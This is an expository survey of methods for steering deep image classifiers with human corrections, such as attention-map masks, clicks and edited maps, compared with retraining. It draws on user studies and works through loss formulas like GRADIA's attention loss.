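# Steering deep neural networks with human corrections, and what it costs compared with retraining

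## What steering a trained network means, and what it is compared with

Steering a trained neural network means using a person's corrections to change how it behaves in future. The person might be an engineer who notices that an image classifier relies on the wrong part of the picture, a physician who redraws a badly traced heart on a scan, or a safety driver who takes the wheel. The conventional remedy in each case is retraining, which means gathering new data or relabeling the old data and then training the network again. Steering is worthwhile only where it works better than retraining, or works as well with less effort.

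### How a network gets its behaviour

A deep neural network is a long formula that turns input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. The formula is made up of many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The largest networks have billions of weights or more, and nearly all of them are random before training.

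Training sets the weights by way of a loss, a number that is large when the answers are wrong. For *n* examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ scores a single answer. Calculus yields the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest. The training program takes a small step the opposite way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, with $\eta$ for the size of the step, and does so over and over on small batches of examples. Nothing in $L$ favours one route to a correct answer over another.

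An engineer who suspects that a classifier mistakes meadows for cows will find no line of code that tells it to label grass as a cow. The program code describes the layers and the update rule, and the same code could train a network to recognise cows or tumours. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with traditional engineering, in which a designer specifies a system's structure. A network's internal structure comes from optimisation, and what its individual neurons encode remains largely unknown.

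### Right answer, right reason, right manner

People want a network to give the right answer, to base that answer on features that belong to the task, and to behave in an acceptable manner. A chatbot can be correct and well-grounded but still rude, and a self-driving car can reach its destination but brake uncomfortably hard. An ordinary classifier's loss measures only whether the answer is right.

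A network can give the right answer for a poor reason, or the wrong answer despite a sensible one. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that labels photographs as showing a man or a woman. It labeled one photograph correctly but based its prediction on a bicycle. It labeled another incorrectly even though it based its prediction on the man's beard, a sensible feature to use.

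The bicycle is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In the standard example, most training photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can get a low loss by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the usual accuracy test misses this because engineers split their data at random into a training part and a test part, so the test cows stand on grass too. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the pictures no longer followed it.

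Shape and position predicted the answer equally well in those training pictures, so further training on them could not have taught the network which one people meant. A person's correction adds the missing information, but so do new photographs of cows on beaches, which is why retraining is a serious alternative. More data of the same sort helps much less. Geirhos and colleagues argue that large datasets keep their systematic biases, and shortcuts persist in current models. For example, in *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a model that matches images to text to search a collection of face photographs for "good", and smiling faces were overrepresented in the results.

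Engineers often use an attention map, a heat map laid over the picture, to see what a prediction is based on. Warm colours mark the regions that influenced the prediction strongly, and cool colours mark the rest. The warm area covers the cow if the cow classifier is sound, but covers the meadow if the classifier relies on the shortcut. Despite the name, these maps are different from the attention layers inside a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The discussion of methods that train on these maps covers how a program computes them and how they can be used in the loss.

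Some shortcuts rely on cues that people can hardly see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the photographs of ImageNet, a standard training set, under 22 different JPEG settings, and varied how strongly each class of object was tied to one setting. When the tie was strong, the trained network recognised fewer objects in ordinary test photographs and more in test photographs recompressed by the same rule, because it had learned to use the compression traces as a cue. These traces are largely invisible, so a method that depends on someone noticing the fault in a picture is at a disadvantage.

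### The correction loop

Most steering methods follow the same cycle. Its steps are easy to see in DeepFuse, a tool that puts them all in one interface for engineers who work on image classifiers (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023, *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*).

1. Find a fault. DeepFuse gathers the images in which the attention map overlaps with a contextual object, such as a snowboard in a classifier of men and women.
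2. Express the correction. The tool proposes a region that leaves the object out, and the engineer confirms it or draws a better one.
3. Apply it. DeepFuse trains the network further, with penalties both for wrong answers and for attention outside the confirmed region.
4. Check the result. The engineer compares accuracy and attention maps from before and after.
5. Repeat, with whatever faults remain or have newly appeared.

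The fourth step is easy to skimp on. A network's components can each contribute to several behaviours, so a change meant for one behaviour can also shift others, which is called a collateral change. Three of the eight machine-learning practitioners whom Labarta and colleagues interviewed raised this worry after trying to correct a network by hand. One of the three asked for a global score to judge whether a local fix was worth its effects elsewhere.

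The cycle of training, viewing and correcting is older than deep learning's success. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described it in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), and Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Power to the People* (2014), credit them with bringing the term "interactive machine learning" into human-computer interaction. Fails and Olsen's tool, Crayons, let interface designers with no knowledge of machine learning build a pixel classifier. To make a hand tracker, a designer painted a little "skin" and "background" onto a photograph, looked at how the classifier coloured in the rest, and painted over its mistakes.

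Crayons was designed for speed. In the companion paper, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen wanted a new classifier within one to three seconds of each request, because painting stops being interactive if the wait runs beyond minutes. They considered neural networks but rejected them because training would take far too long to converge. They chose decision trees instead, which sort examples by one feature at a time and discard features that do not help. They did not need the classifier to generalise well to new cases, since the designer could correct it so quickly.

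Their own user test provides a little evidence against that trade. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of tools for outlining objects in images, reports that ten users worked with two fitting algorithms in alternating order. They finished a skin classifier in three to four minutes on average with the algorithm that generalised better, but needed more than ten minutes with the one that fitted faster. The sample is small and there are no significance tests, but the result suggests that people can tolerate slower updates if each correction generalises better.

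Deep networks make people wait much longer to see the effect of a correction. Training one from scratch takes a great many gradient steps through millions of weights or more, so the result may come hours or days later. Faster chips can shorten the wait, but they don't show a person who corrects one output which of the network's features the correction will disturb. Crayons chose among about 175 ready-made features per pixel, whereas a deep network forms its own during training. Quick interactive correction was already possible with some neural networks. Amershi and colleagues describe the Wekinator, a 2011 system in which musicians trained a neural network to turn gestures into sounds and adjusted their teaching as they heard the results. Some later tools have restored part of this quick exchange by starting from a network that already works. Cellpose 2.0, which outlines cells in microscope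 images, retrains between one corrected image and the next.

### One output, or all the later ones

A correction steers a network only if it changes the network's later behaviour, not just the output being corrected. Whether the weights changed is a poor guide to whether a correction will persist, as two of Sporring's cases show. BIFSeg, a medical tool, uses a person's scribbles on a scan to adapt network weights to that particular image, and the adaptation is not meant to carry over to the next patient's scan. MultiverSeg leaves its weights unchanged but keeps each finished image and its outline as context for later images, so past corrections continue to affect new results.

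In a study by Labarta and colleagues, eight practitioners used sliders to adjust the internal components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Working on one picture at a time, they tried to repair two planted faults, one of which was that words printed on an image overrode what it showed. All eight repaired both, but three pointed out that fixing a fault on one picture does not guarantee that it is fixed on the next. They were right, and the same caution applies to many impressive demonstrations of steering.

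Activation steering adds a vector to a network's internal state while it runs. An operator can add the vector for one reply, which affects only that reply, or for every reply, which steers future behaviour for as long as the vector stays switched on. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) counts it as an advantage that the method leaves the weights alone and needs no fine-tuning. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticizes run-time methods in general for adjusting outputs while leaving the learned association in place. Both points are correct.

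### What steering has to beat

Retraining takes several forms, and how good a steering method looks can depend on which one its inventors chose as the baseline. The most thorough is training from scratch, which starts with new random weights and uses a new or repaired dataset. This removes the old fault if the new data break the correlation that caused it, but it discards all the computation used to train the old network.

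Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and takes further gradient steps on new examples. If all the weights can change, the network's behavior can change a great deal, including where it was already fine. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but Parent and colleagues ruled it out for their tool as computationally infeasible in many settings.

A lighter version freezes nearly all of the network's weights and retrains only the last layer, which turns features into labels, or trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. Stojnić and colleagues did something close to this for the camera and compression shortcuts. They added a single linear layer on top of a trained network and trained that layer so that a second classifier could no longer predict the JPEG settings from the features, while keeping the features near their old values. This reduced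 sensitivity to the traces across a range of well-known vision models.

Language models can also be fine-tuned on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same question, and training raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. This method is the natural baseline for complaints about a reply's manner, which have no single correct label.

These baselines overlap with steering, because several steering methods are fine-tuning with a richer human signal. Gao and colleagues call their method, GRADIA, a fine-tuning pipeline. In one of their experiments, every condition fine-tuned the same sort of classifier. One baseline used the images with wrong answers and an ordinary loss, another added the penalty on attention, and the remaining conditions brought in images that people had picked out because the attention looked unreasonable. The experiment compared training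 with a label to training with a label plus a drawn region. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes the wider family of methods, which add a term for a human-supplied explanation to the usual loss.

Conversely, a steering method can use the same kind of training signal as fine-tuning and differ only in where it changes the network. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) starts from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, as preference fine-tuning does. It adapts a preference-training objective to learn one vector for a middle layer while the weights stay fixed. A claim that steering beats fine-tuning therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the methods differed in the signal or in the place of the change.

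People seem willing to give richer feedback than labels. Amershi and colleagues recount an experiment in which people saw paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and could correct its mistakes in any way they liked. They gave about 500 pieces of feedback, of many kinds besides labels. But drawing a region generally takes longer than ticking a label, so a fair test needs the same human time and the same computing on both sides.

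Three words carry the comparison from this point on:

- Effectiveness is how far the network's behaviour on inputs that nobody corrected moves towards what the person expects, less any collateral change.
- Cost is the human time and the computing that the whole loop consumes, including the search for faults.
- Usefulness is whether people with a real network to mend get more from steering, for what it costs them, than from retraining.

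Usefulness is the hardest to measure, and studies often report users' opinions instead. In Sun and colleagues' study, 12 engineers spent two days with DeepFuse, using it on a gender classifier supplied by the researchers. More than 80 per cent of them then predicted that the tool would improve their ability to assess weaknesses and raise performance.

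## Finding the errors and recording a person's correction

Before they built DeepFuse, Sun and colleagues interviewed five practitioners who use attention maps to check the image classifiers they build. The classifiers' tasks included spotting fake receipts, detecting faces and sorting images into more than 4,000 classes. All five had strong reasons for using the maps, but three described the work as exhausting. One wished he could look at the map for every image, but he had to write code to lay the maps out on a screen, and his datasets were too big. He usually checked only the images the classifier had got wrong, or even fewer. The engineer with thousands of classes checked only a few major ones.

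Four of the five also doubted what they found. They chose which images to inspect by gut feeling, so when a map looked strange, they could not tell whether it was noise or a sign of a wider fault. One compared this to cherry-picking, and another had no way to measure how much a fault mattered across the dataset.

The participants could find a fault without knowing how to remove it. Sun and colleagues write that every participant found it hard, or often infeasible, to change a network as intended, although their tally attributes this complaint to only two of the five. One of the two had tried the conventional remedy of adding data to counterbalance the failing class, and was looking for alternatives because the results were not promising. The other wished for a drawing program in which he could mark the features the network had missed and then retrain it.

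They also worried about the effort involved. One would probably refuse any tool that took more effort than he already spent on diagnosis. Another pointed out that outside annotators need training, and he did not want that burden to fall on engineers. The sample was only five people, recruited through a company bulletin and industry acquaintances, so it cannot show how common these complaints are. But the complaints gave the designers a clear goal of making faults easier to find and corrections easy to record.

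### Right for an unreasonable reason

An engineer who inspects only the wrong answers will miss many of the shortcuts. Gao and colleagues designed the reasonability matrix to catch them. It sorts images by whether the label is accurate and whether the attention is reasonable. To judge the attention, a person looks at the part of the picture under the warm area and answers two yes/no questions:

1. Does the area contain the details needed to classify the image?
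2. Does it contain details that have nothing to do with the task?

The attention counts as reasonable only if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. A map that covers both a man's face and his bicycle fails on the second question.

One annotator sorted 750 images this way for a gender classifier. The totals that Gao and colleagues report work out as follows.

| | Reasonable attention | Unreasonable attention |
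|---|---|---|
| Accurate label | 455 | 176 |
| Inaccurate label | 63 | 56 |

Checking only the 119 images that the model mislabeled would have found 56 of the 232 cases of unreasonable attention. The model labeled the other 176 correctly, so an accuracy check misses them, and they cause errors only later, for example when a bicycle appears next to a woman.

For the 63 images in the bottom left corner, the network's attention is already in the right place but its prediction is wrong, so redrawing the attention would help little. Gao and colleagues suggest that the training set may have too few images of that type, in which case the obvious remedy is to add more.

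### Sorting and redrawing in DeepFuse

Answering two questions about every image is slow, so DeepFuse uses an object detector to guess the answers. The detector recognises 80 types of everyday object. DeepFuse lists the types that appear in the warm areas, most frequent first, and the engineer ticks those relevant to the task, such as "person". DeepFuse then groups the images by the object the network attended to. A green border suggests reasonable attention and a yellow one unreasonable attention. Mislabeled images are on the left of the screen and correctly labeled ones on the right.

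The engineer now only has to review the guesses. A click can flip the verdict on one image, on a whole object group, or on all the accurate or all the inaccurate images at once. For each image still marked unreasonable, DeepFuse provides the detector's outline of the relevant object as a suggested mask, which the engineer can redraw by hand.

In the later trial, 12 engineers each spent about 25 minutes on average on this work for a set of 500 images, with individual times from 12 to 47 minutes. The average is about three seconds an image, which would be hard to reach if they had to draw every mask. Four engineers asked for better adjustment tools, for instance because curves and areas near the image border were awkward to draw.

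DeepFuse can name only shortcuts that involve the 80 object types its detector recognizes. Grass is not one of them, so if a cow classifier relied on the meadow, DeepFuse would produce no "grass" group, and the engineer would have to notice that the classifier's attention is not on the cow. The suggested masks can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues list neckties among the contextual objects that a gender classifier should ignore, yet an outline of a whole person will usually include the tie.

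DeepFuse also fills in the reasonability matrix automatically when the engineer evaluates the corrected network, using one of three rules. The strict rule requires all of the network's attention to fall on relevant objects, the moderate rule requires most of it to, and the relaxed rule requires only some overlap. The same network can look sound under the relaxed rule and poor under the strict one, so a before-and-after comparison is fair only if both evaluations use the same rule.

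### Clicks instead of outlines

A person can also give the network much less than a mask. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention*, let users left-click the centre of the region that the network should use and right-click regions that it should ignore. For a single left click at point $p$, the training penalty is

$$\left\|\frac{\sum_i v_i c_i}{\sum_i v_i}-p\right\|$$

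where $c_i$ is the position of pixel $i$ on the attention map and $v_i$ is its attention value. The fraction is the map's centre of gravity, so the penalty is the distance from there to the click. A right click selects a patch of the map and adds up the attention inside it, which training then pushes towards zero.

A click is quick because it doesn't record the object's shape, but this means the left-click penalty can miss an error. If the attention is split evenly between the water to the left of a boat and the water to the right, its centre of gravity is on the boat and the penalty is zero. The user has to right-click the water to correct that.

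He and colleagues also changed which images the user sees. In active learning, a program picks the images on which a person's input should improve the network most, often those where the network is least certain. Their version fits a statistical model to the attention maps of all the unlabeled images and shows the user the images with the most typical maps, because a widespread fault is expected to produce many similar maps. A rare fault would presumably appear late in this order.

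To test both ideas, 16 students with some machine learning experience each completed four 45-minute tasks in varying order, correcting an airplane-and-boat classifier that started at 81.1 per cent accuracy.

| Method | Seconds per image | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines, random images | 8.66 | 82.0% |
| Clicks, random images | 6.68 | 82.2% |
| Outlines, selected images | 7.32 | 83.1% |
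| Clicks, selected images | 5.31 | 84.3% |

Clicking cut the time per image by 23 per cent for random images and by 27 per cent for selected ones. Clicking and selection together cut it by 39 per cent. Selection improved accuracy more, adding a percentage point when people drew outlines, whereas clicking on random images added almost nothing. He and colleagues think selection also saved time because the chosen images had similar errors, so users could decide faster.

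The students drew their outlines by hand, without suggested masks, so the experiment does not show that clicking is faster than confirming DeepFuse's suggestions. It also does not measure the advantage over retraining, because all four tasks involved guiding the attention. Some of the rise from 81.1 per cent might have come from ordinary fine-tuning on the same images.

Twelve of the 16 students preferred clicking. One said of drawing outlines, "I did not think that I was using my knowledge at all". The four who preferred outlines mostly expected the exact shape to produce a more accurate network, and some thought they would lose concentration while making many simple clicks.

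### What people take from a map

All of these tools rely on the person learning something true from the attention map. But the map is an approximation, and the person looking at it cannot tell how accurate it is.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the effect of less accurate explanations on 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw a jagged line with a coloured highlight and had to predict whether an AI would label it A or B. The supposed AI was a simple rule that labelled the line A if one stretch contained an added peak and B if it contained an added valley. The rest of the line had random bumps of similar size, so people needed the highlight to know where to look. For one group, the highlight covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55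 per cent of the highlight fell on that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

People predicted 69 per cent of the labels correctly when the highlights were fully correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their score was 62.5 per cent with highlights that were 85 per cent correct, 54 per cent with highlights that were 70 per cent correct, and 52.5 per cent with highlights that were 55 per cent correct. The drops from full correctness to 70 and 55 per cent were clear, but the results did not establish whether 85 per cent correctness was worse than 100. Because every group saw highlights, the results also don't show whether the bad ones misled people or merely failed to help them.

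Many participants stayed near chance even when they saw perfect highlights. Only 23 of the 51 people in that group predicted at least 80 per cent of the labels correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern that decided the label. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the two groups with the worst highlights, about four in ten agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

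These percentages should not carry over directly to photographs. An engineer who sees a heat map highlight a bicycle knows that bicycles have no bearing on gender, whereas Baer and colleagues chose their task so that such knowledge could not help. The low share of people who could name the rule is more worrying for the correction loop, because deciding from a handful of maps that the network wrongly relies on bicycles requires a theory of how the network works, while marking a face on one image does not.

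People also infer things that an explanation does not show. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about explanations of a credit-limit decision. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but they rarely noticed when a question went beyond it, and they filled the gap with assumptions. One explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would raise an applicant's score, and seven of the nine assumed that the features in that set had mattered most for the original score. Seeing several explanations side by side did not reliably help, and some participants took apparent agreement between two explanations as confirmation of their mistaken reading.

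In a follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot did help participants become significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. It told them why the current explanation could not answer the question, then supplied one that could. The study used tables of credit data, but attention maps have a similar limitation. A warm-coloured area on a face shows which region the network relied on, but not whether it responded to the jaw or the makeup. An engineer who marks that map as reasonable is assuming that the network used the right feature.

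### Errors in the correction itself

Once people have seen a fault, they still have to correct it accurately, many times in a row. The order in which people see things can affect their judgement. In a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, people who saw an AI's correct outputs first came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes themselves. The participants could not correct the AI, so it was unclear whether the same would happen when people correct an AI repeatedly.

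Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people. Participants looked at heavily blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed which region had led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves.

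In the first experiment, everyone saw 40 images, and 60 per cent of the boxes were exactly right. One group saw most of the misplaced boxes in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly. The order made almost no difference, and in every group the participants' boxes covered about three-quarters of the true face area on average. The one clear effect was on hard images with misplaced boxes, where the boxes of people who had seen the errors early overlapped the wrong box by 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the other groups. Seeing errors early seems to have made people slightly more sceptical.

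The second experiment had two sessions, with a fake model update between them. In the first session, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. Coverage in the second session was 78 per cent in all three groups, and the first session had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the model. These results are reassuring because a program that chooses which images to show, like that of He and colleagues, may group similar errors together.

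The difficulty of the image mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88 per cent of the face on easy images and 62 per cent on hard ones. They also did worse when the box was misplaced (69 per cent, against 80 when it was correct). Part of that gap comes from the task itself, because confirming a correct box gives a perfect score and dragging a box rarely does. No network learned from these corrections, so nobody knows how much harm the errors would have done.

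The participants' errors were easy to measure because a face has one correct location. The right place for a classifier's attention is much less obvious. Six of the 12 engineers in the DeepFuse trial said adjusting attention can be subjective, and one noted that people still exploring a model may not yet have a standard for good attention.

Clear instructions seem to help annotators agree. Gao and colleagues had three annotators watch a 15-minute video about the criteria and take a short quiz before judging attention maps. Each pair reached a kappa of 0.75 to 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators were answering yes/no questions, and people who agree that a map is unreasonable may still draw different masks. Sun and colleagues expect the problem to be worse where the task needs expertise, as in finding tuberculosis on a chest X-ray.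 For DeepFuse they chose RES, a training method whose designers assumed that people's masks would be inexact and incomplete.

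## Training a network to look where a person points

A mask changes nothing in a network until the training program can turn it into a number. The number has to be large when the attention map and the mask disagree, and small when they match. This is the attention loss, and most methods that learn from masks add it to the prediction loss, the usual penalty for wrong answers:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{pred}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{att}}(\theta)$$

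The factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly the masks influence training. With $\lambda=0$, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With a larger $\lambda$, each training step also adjusts the weights to bring the map closer to the mask. If a shortcut and a proper feature predict the training labels equally well, the prediction loss is the same for both, so a modest attention loss can determine which one the network uses. If the shortcut predicts the labels better, the prediction loss favors the shortcut while the attention loss favors the proper feature, and the result depends heavily on $\lambda$.

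### Forbidding a region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used one of the simplest maps available, the input gradient. For every pixel, it gives the rate at which the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and it costs about as much to compute as one ordinary prediction. A person marks the pixels that the network should ignore, which sets $A_{nd}=1$ for pixel $d$ of picture $n$ and leaves 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

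$$\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the prediction loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. The middle term is the attention loss, which grows when the output is sensitive to a forbidden pixel. The last term penalizes large weights and does not depend on the person's marks.

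Ross and colleagues decided against the alternative of rewarding sensitivity in the right region, because when a network is confident in its answer, its output barely changes in response to small changes anywhere in the input. Its gradients can be close to zero even on the object, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

The clearest test by Ross and colleagues used handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each training picture had a small grey square in one corner, and its shade revealed the digit. In the test pictures the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training pictures right but only 55 per cent of the test pictures. When the researchers penalised the network for relying on the squares in every training picture, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same level as retraining it on digits without squares. Marking the squares took no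 extra work because the researchers had placed them and knew where they were.

A second experiment gives a rough idea of how many pictures a person would have to mark. The researchers made tiny coloured pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network used the corner rule every time they trained it. Forbidding the corners switched it to the top-row rule, but the researchers had to mark about 1,000 pictures, or 5 per cent of the training set. When every training batch included some marked pictures, 50 were enough.

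Ross and colleagues warn against choosing $\lambda_1$ by the usual method, which is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data, when those data contain the same shortcut as the training data. The network that uses the shortcut most may then score best. They recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction loss and the attention loss are about equal. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small did little harm, but a much larger one made the attention loss outweigh the prediction loss and left the network guessing at random.

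Another version of the method needs no marks. A program trains a network, finds the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains a new network that is barred from relying on those pixels. Repeating this produces a series of networks that rely on different features, and an expert can then pick the one that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits with grey squares, one extra round restored normal accuracy, although the last networks in the series began to rely on the squares again. Choosing among a few finished networks is much less work than marking a thousand pictures, but each candidate requires a full training run.

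### Editing a map that the network uses

Unlike an input gradient, the heat map in an attention branch network is part of how the network reaches its answer. The network computes the map and weights its features by it before classifying the picture, so a person can edit the map and see the answer change. In one example from *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues, 2019), the network labelled a picture "soccer ball". After someone erased the highlighted area on the ball and highlighted the dog instead, the answer became "Dalmatian".

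They repeated this for 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had got wrong, and editing the maps corrected 168 of them. The network still got the other 832 wrong even with its attention where a person had put it, so most of these errors had some other cause, or at least one that editing a coarse map of 14 by 14 cells could not fix.

These edits correct one output at a time. To steer later outputs, Mitsuhara and colleagues fine-tuned the network with an attention loss of $\gamma\lVert M'-M\rVert_2$, where $M$ is the network's map, $M'$ is the edited map and $\gamma$ has the same role as $\lambda$. They froze the feature-extraction layers and trained only the part that produces the map and the part that classifies.

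Editing the maps took a lot of human work and improved results on ImageNet only slightly. Forty-three people edited 30,917 maps, all from misclassified training pictures in the 100 categories where the network did worst. The error rate on those categories fell from 31.16 to 30.88 per cent. If the test used ImageNet's standard 50 validation pictures per category, the network classified 14 more of the 5,000 pictures correctly. With ten categories, a small network's error rate fell further, from 8.4 to 6.2 per cent, but larger networks improved by less than half a percentage point.

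For photographs of birds, the researchers built the maps from circles that people had drawn in an earlier project to show how they told two species apart. The maps raised a mid-sized network's accuracy from 31.7 to 37.4 per cent when it was trained from scratch. When the same network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, it reached 71.7 per cent without the maps, and they added only 0.4 points. Pretraining alone improved accuracy about seven times as much as the maps alone, and pretrained weights are free to download.

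On a set of 201 retina scans on which doctors had outlined the diseased areas, the best network's accuracy rose from 97.2 to 99.2 per cent, or about four more scans classified correctly. The paper describes no control network given the same extra training on labels alone, so some of these gains may come from the extra training rather than the maps.

### How GRADIA builds its map and its loss

GRADIA, the fine-tuning method of Gao and colleagues, includes that control. It also works on an ordinary image classifier, with no added branch, because it computes its attention maps with Grad-CAM, a standard method.

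The later layers of an image classifier produce a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid $A^k$ responds to one kind of pattern and records where in the picture the pattern occurs. Let $Y^c$ be the network's score for a class $c$, such as "man". If one cell $A^k_{ij}$ rises by a tiny amount, the score changes by that amount times $\partial Y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$. The average over all $u\times v$ cells gives a single weight for the grid:

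$$w_k=\frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A pattern with a positive weight raises the score for "man", and one with a negative weight lowers it. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids up and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. GRADIA then stretches the result to run from 0 to 1, so that it has the same scale as a mask:

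$$G=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big),\qquad M=\frac{G-\min G}{\max G-\min G}$$

Take a picture of only four cells, with a man's face at the top left and a bicycle at the top right. One feature map is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere, and another is 1 on the bicycle and 0 elsewhere. Suppose their weights are 0.1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.1 on the face and 0.5 on the bicycle, which stretches to

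$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $M'$ is the mask that a person has drawn around the face. The attention loss is the average absolute gap between the two:

$$\frac{|0.2-1|+|1-0|+0+0}{4}=0.45$$

Suppose training changes the weights to 0.5 for the face and 0.2 for the bicycle. The map becomes $(1,\,0.4;\;0,\,0)$ and the gap falls to $0.4/4=0.10$. The network may have labelled the picture "man" both before and after this change. Because of the stretching, only the ratio of the two weights affects the map, so halving both would change neither the map nor the attention loss.

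Gao and colleagues also considered squaring the gaps. They found that squaring was more sensitive to careless drawing and gave high losses near the edge of a mask, where the marked area may not belong to the object.

GRADIA's full loss treats the groups of the reasonability matrix separately. Three of them contain something to correct: unreasonable attention with an accurate label (UA), unreasonable attention with an inaccurate label (UI), and reasonable attention with an inaccurate label (RI). Each group gets a prediction loss $L^{(p)}$ and an attention loss $L^{(a)}$, with shares that add up to one. The original training pictures have no masks, so they contribute only a prediction loss:

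$$\begin{aligned}L={}&L^{(p)}_{\text{train}}+\alpha L^{(p)}_{\text{UA}}+(1-\alpha)L^{(a)}_{\text{UA}}\\&+\beta L^{(p)}_{\text{UI}}+(1-\beta)L^{(a)}_{\text{UI}}+\gamma L^{(p)}_{\text{RI}}+(1-\gamma)L^{(a)}_{\text{RI}}\end{aligned}$$

The balance factors $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ let an engineer treat the groups differently. The picture of the man with the bicycle belongs to the UA group because the network already labels it correctly. If the network gives "man" a probability of 0.9, the prediction loss is $-\ln 0.9\approx0.11$. With $\alpha=0.25$, the picture adds $0.25\times0.11+0.75\times0.45\approx0.36$ to the total loss, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the attention loss. Gao and colleagues suggest an $\alpha$ below 0.5 for this group so that training concentrates on correcting the attention.

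### What 295 masks changed

Gao and colleagues tested the method on the gender classifier described earlier, which they had trained on 3,500 photographs. Of the 750 photographs the annotator had sorted, 295 had a wrong label, unreasonable attention or both, and the annotator drew a mask for each. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier in four ways and tested each version on 750 new photographs. Three people decided by majority whether the attention in each photograph was reasonable, and seven others rated its quality from 1 to 5.

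| Masks used in fine-tuning | Correct labels | Attention judged reasonable | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.13% | 45.2% | 2.82 |
| 119, for wrong labels | 82.53% | 72.4% | 3.68 |
| 232, for unreasonable attention | 81.86% | 79.5% | 3.81 |
| 295, for either fault | 82.93% | 81.6% | 3.97 |

The masks had a large effect on the attention but almost none on accuracy. Accuracy in the first and last rows differs by six photographs out of 750, which is not statistically significant, so an engineer who only cares about the labels would have gained nothing reliable from the annotator's work.

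The first 119 masks account for most of the improvement in attention, and anyone can find those photographs by looking for wrong labels. The other masks helped too, but judgements of reasonableness did not differ significantly between 232 and 295 masks. A team with little time could probably stop well before 295.

Without masks, the classifier mislabelled 134 test photographs, and its attention was reasonable on 33 of them. After training with all 295 masks, it mislabelled 128, and its attention was reasonable on 94. Most of the remaining mistakes therefore come with a sensible-looking map, which makes them harder to spot by eye. Gao and colleagues also noticed that the warm areas of the maps had shrunk. Where the attention had already been in the right place, it sometimes became so concentrated that a person could no longer recognise anything in it. They suspect that this caused some of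 the wrong labels, and they propose a further penalty for maps that leave out the obvious object.

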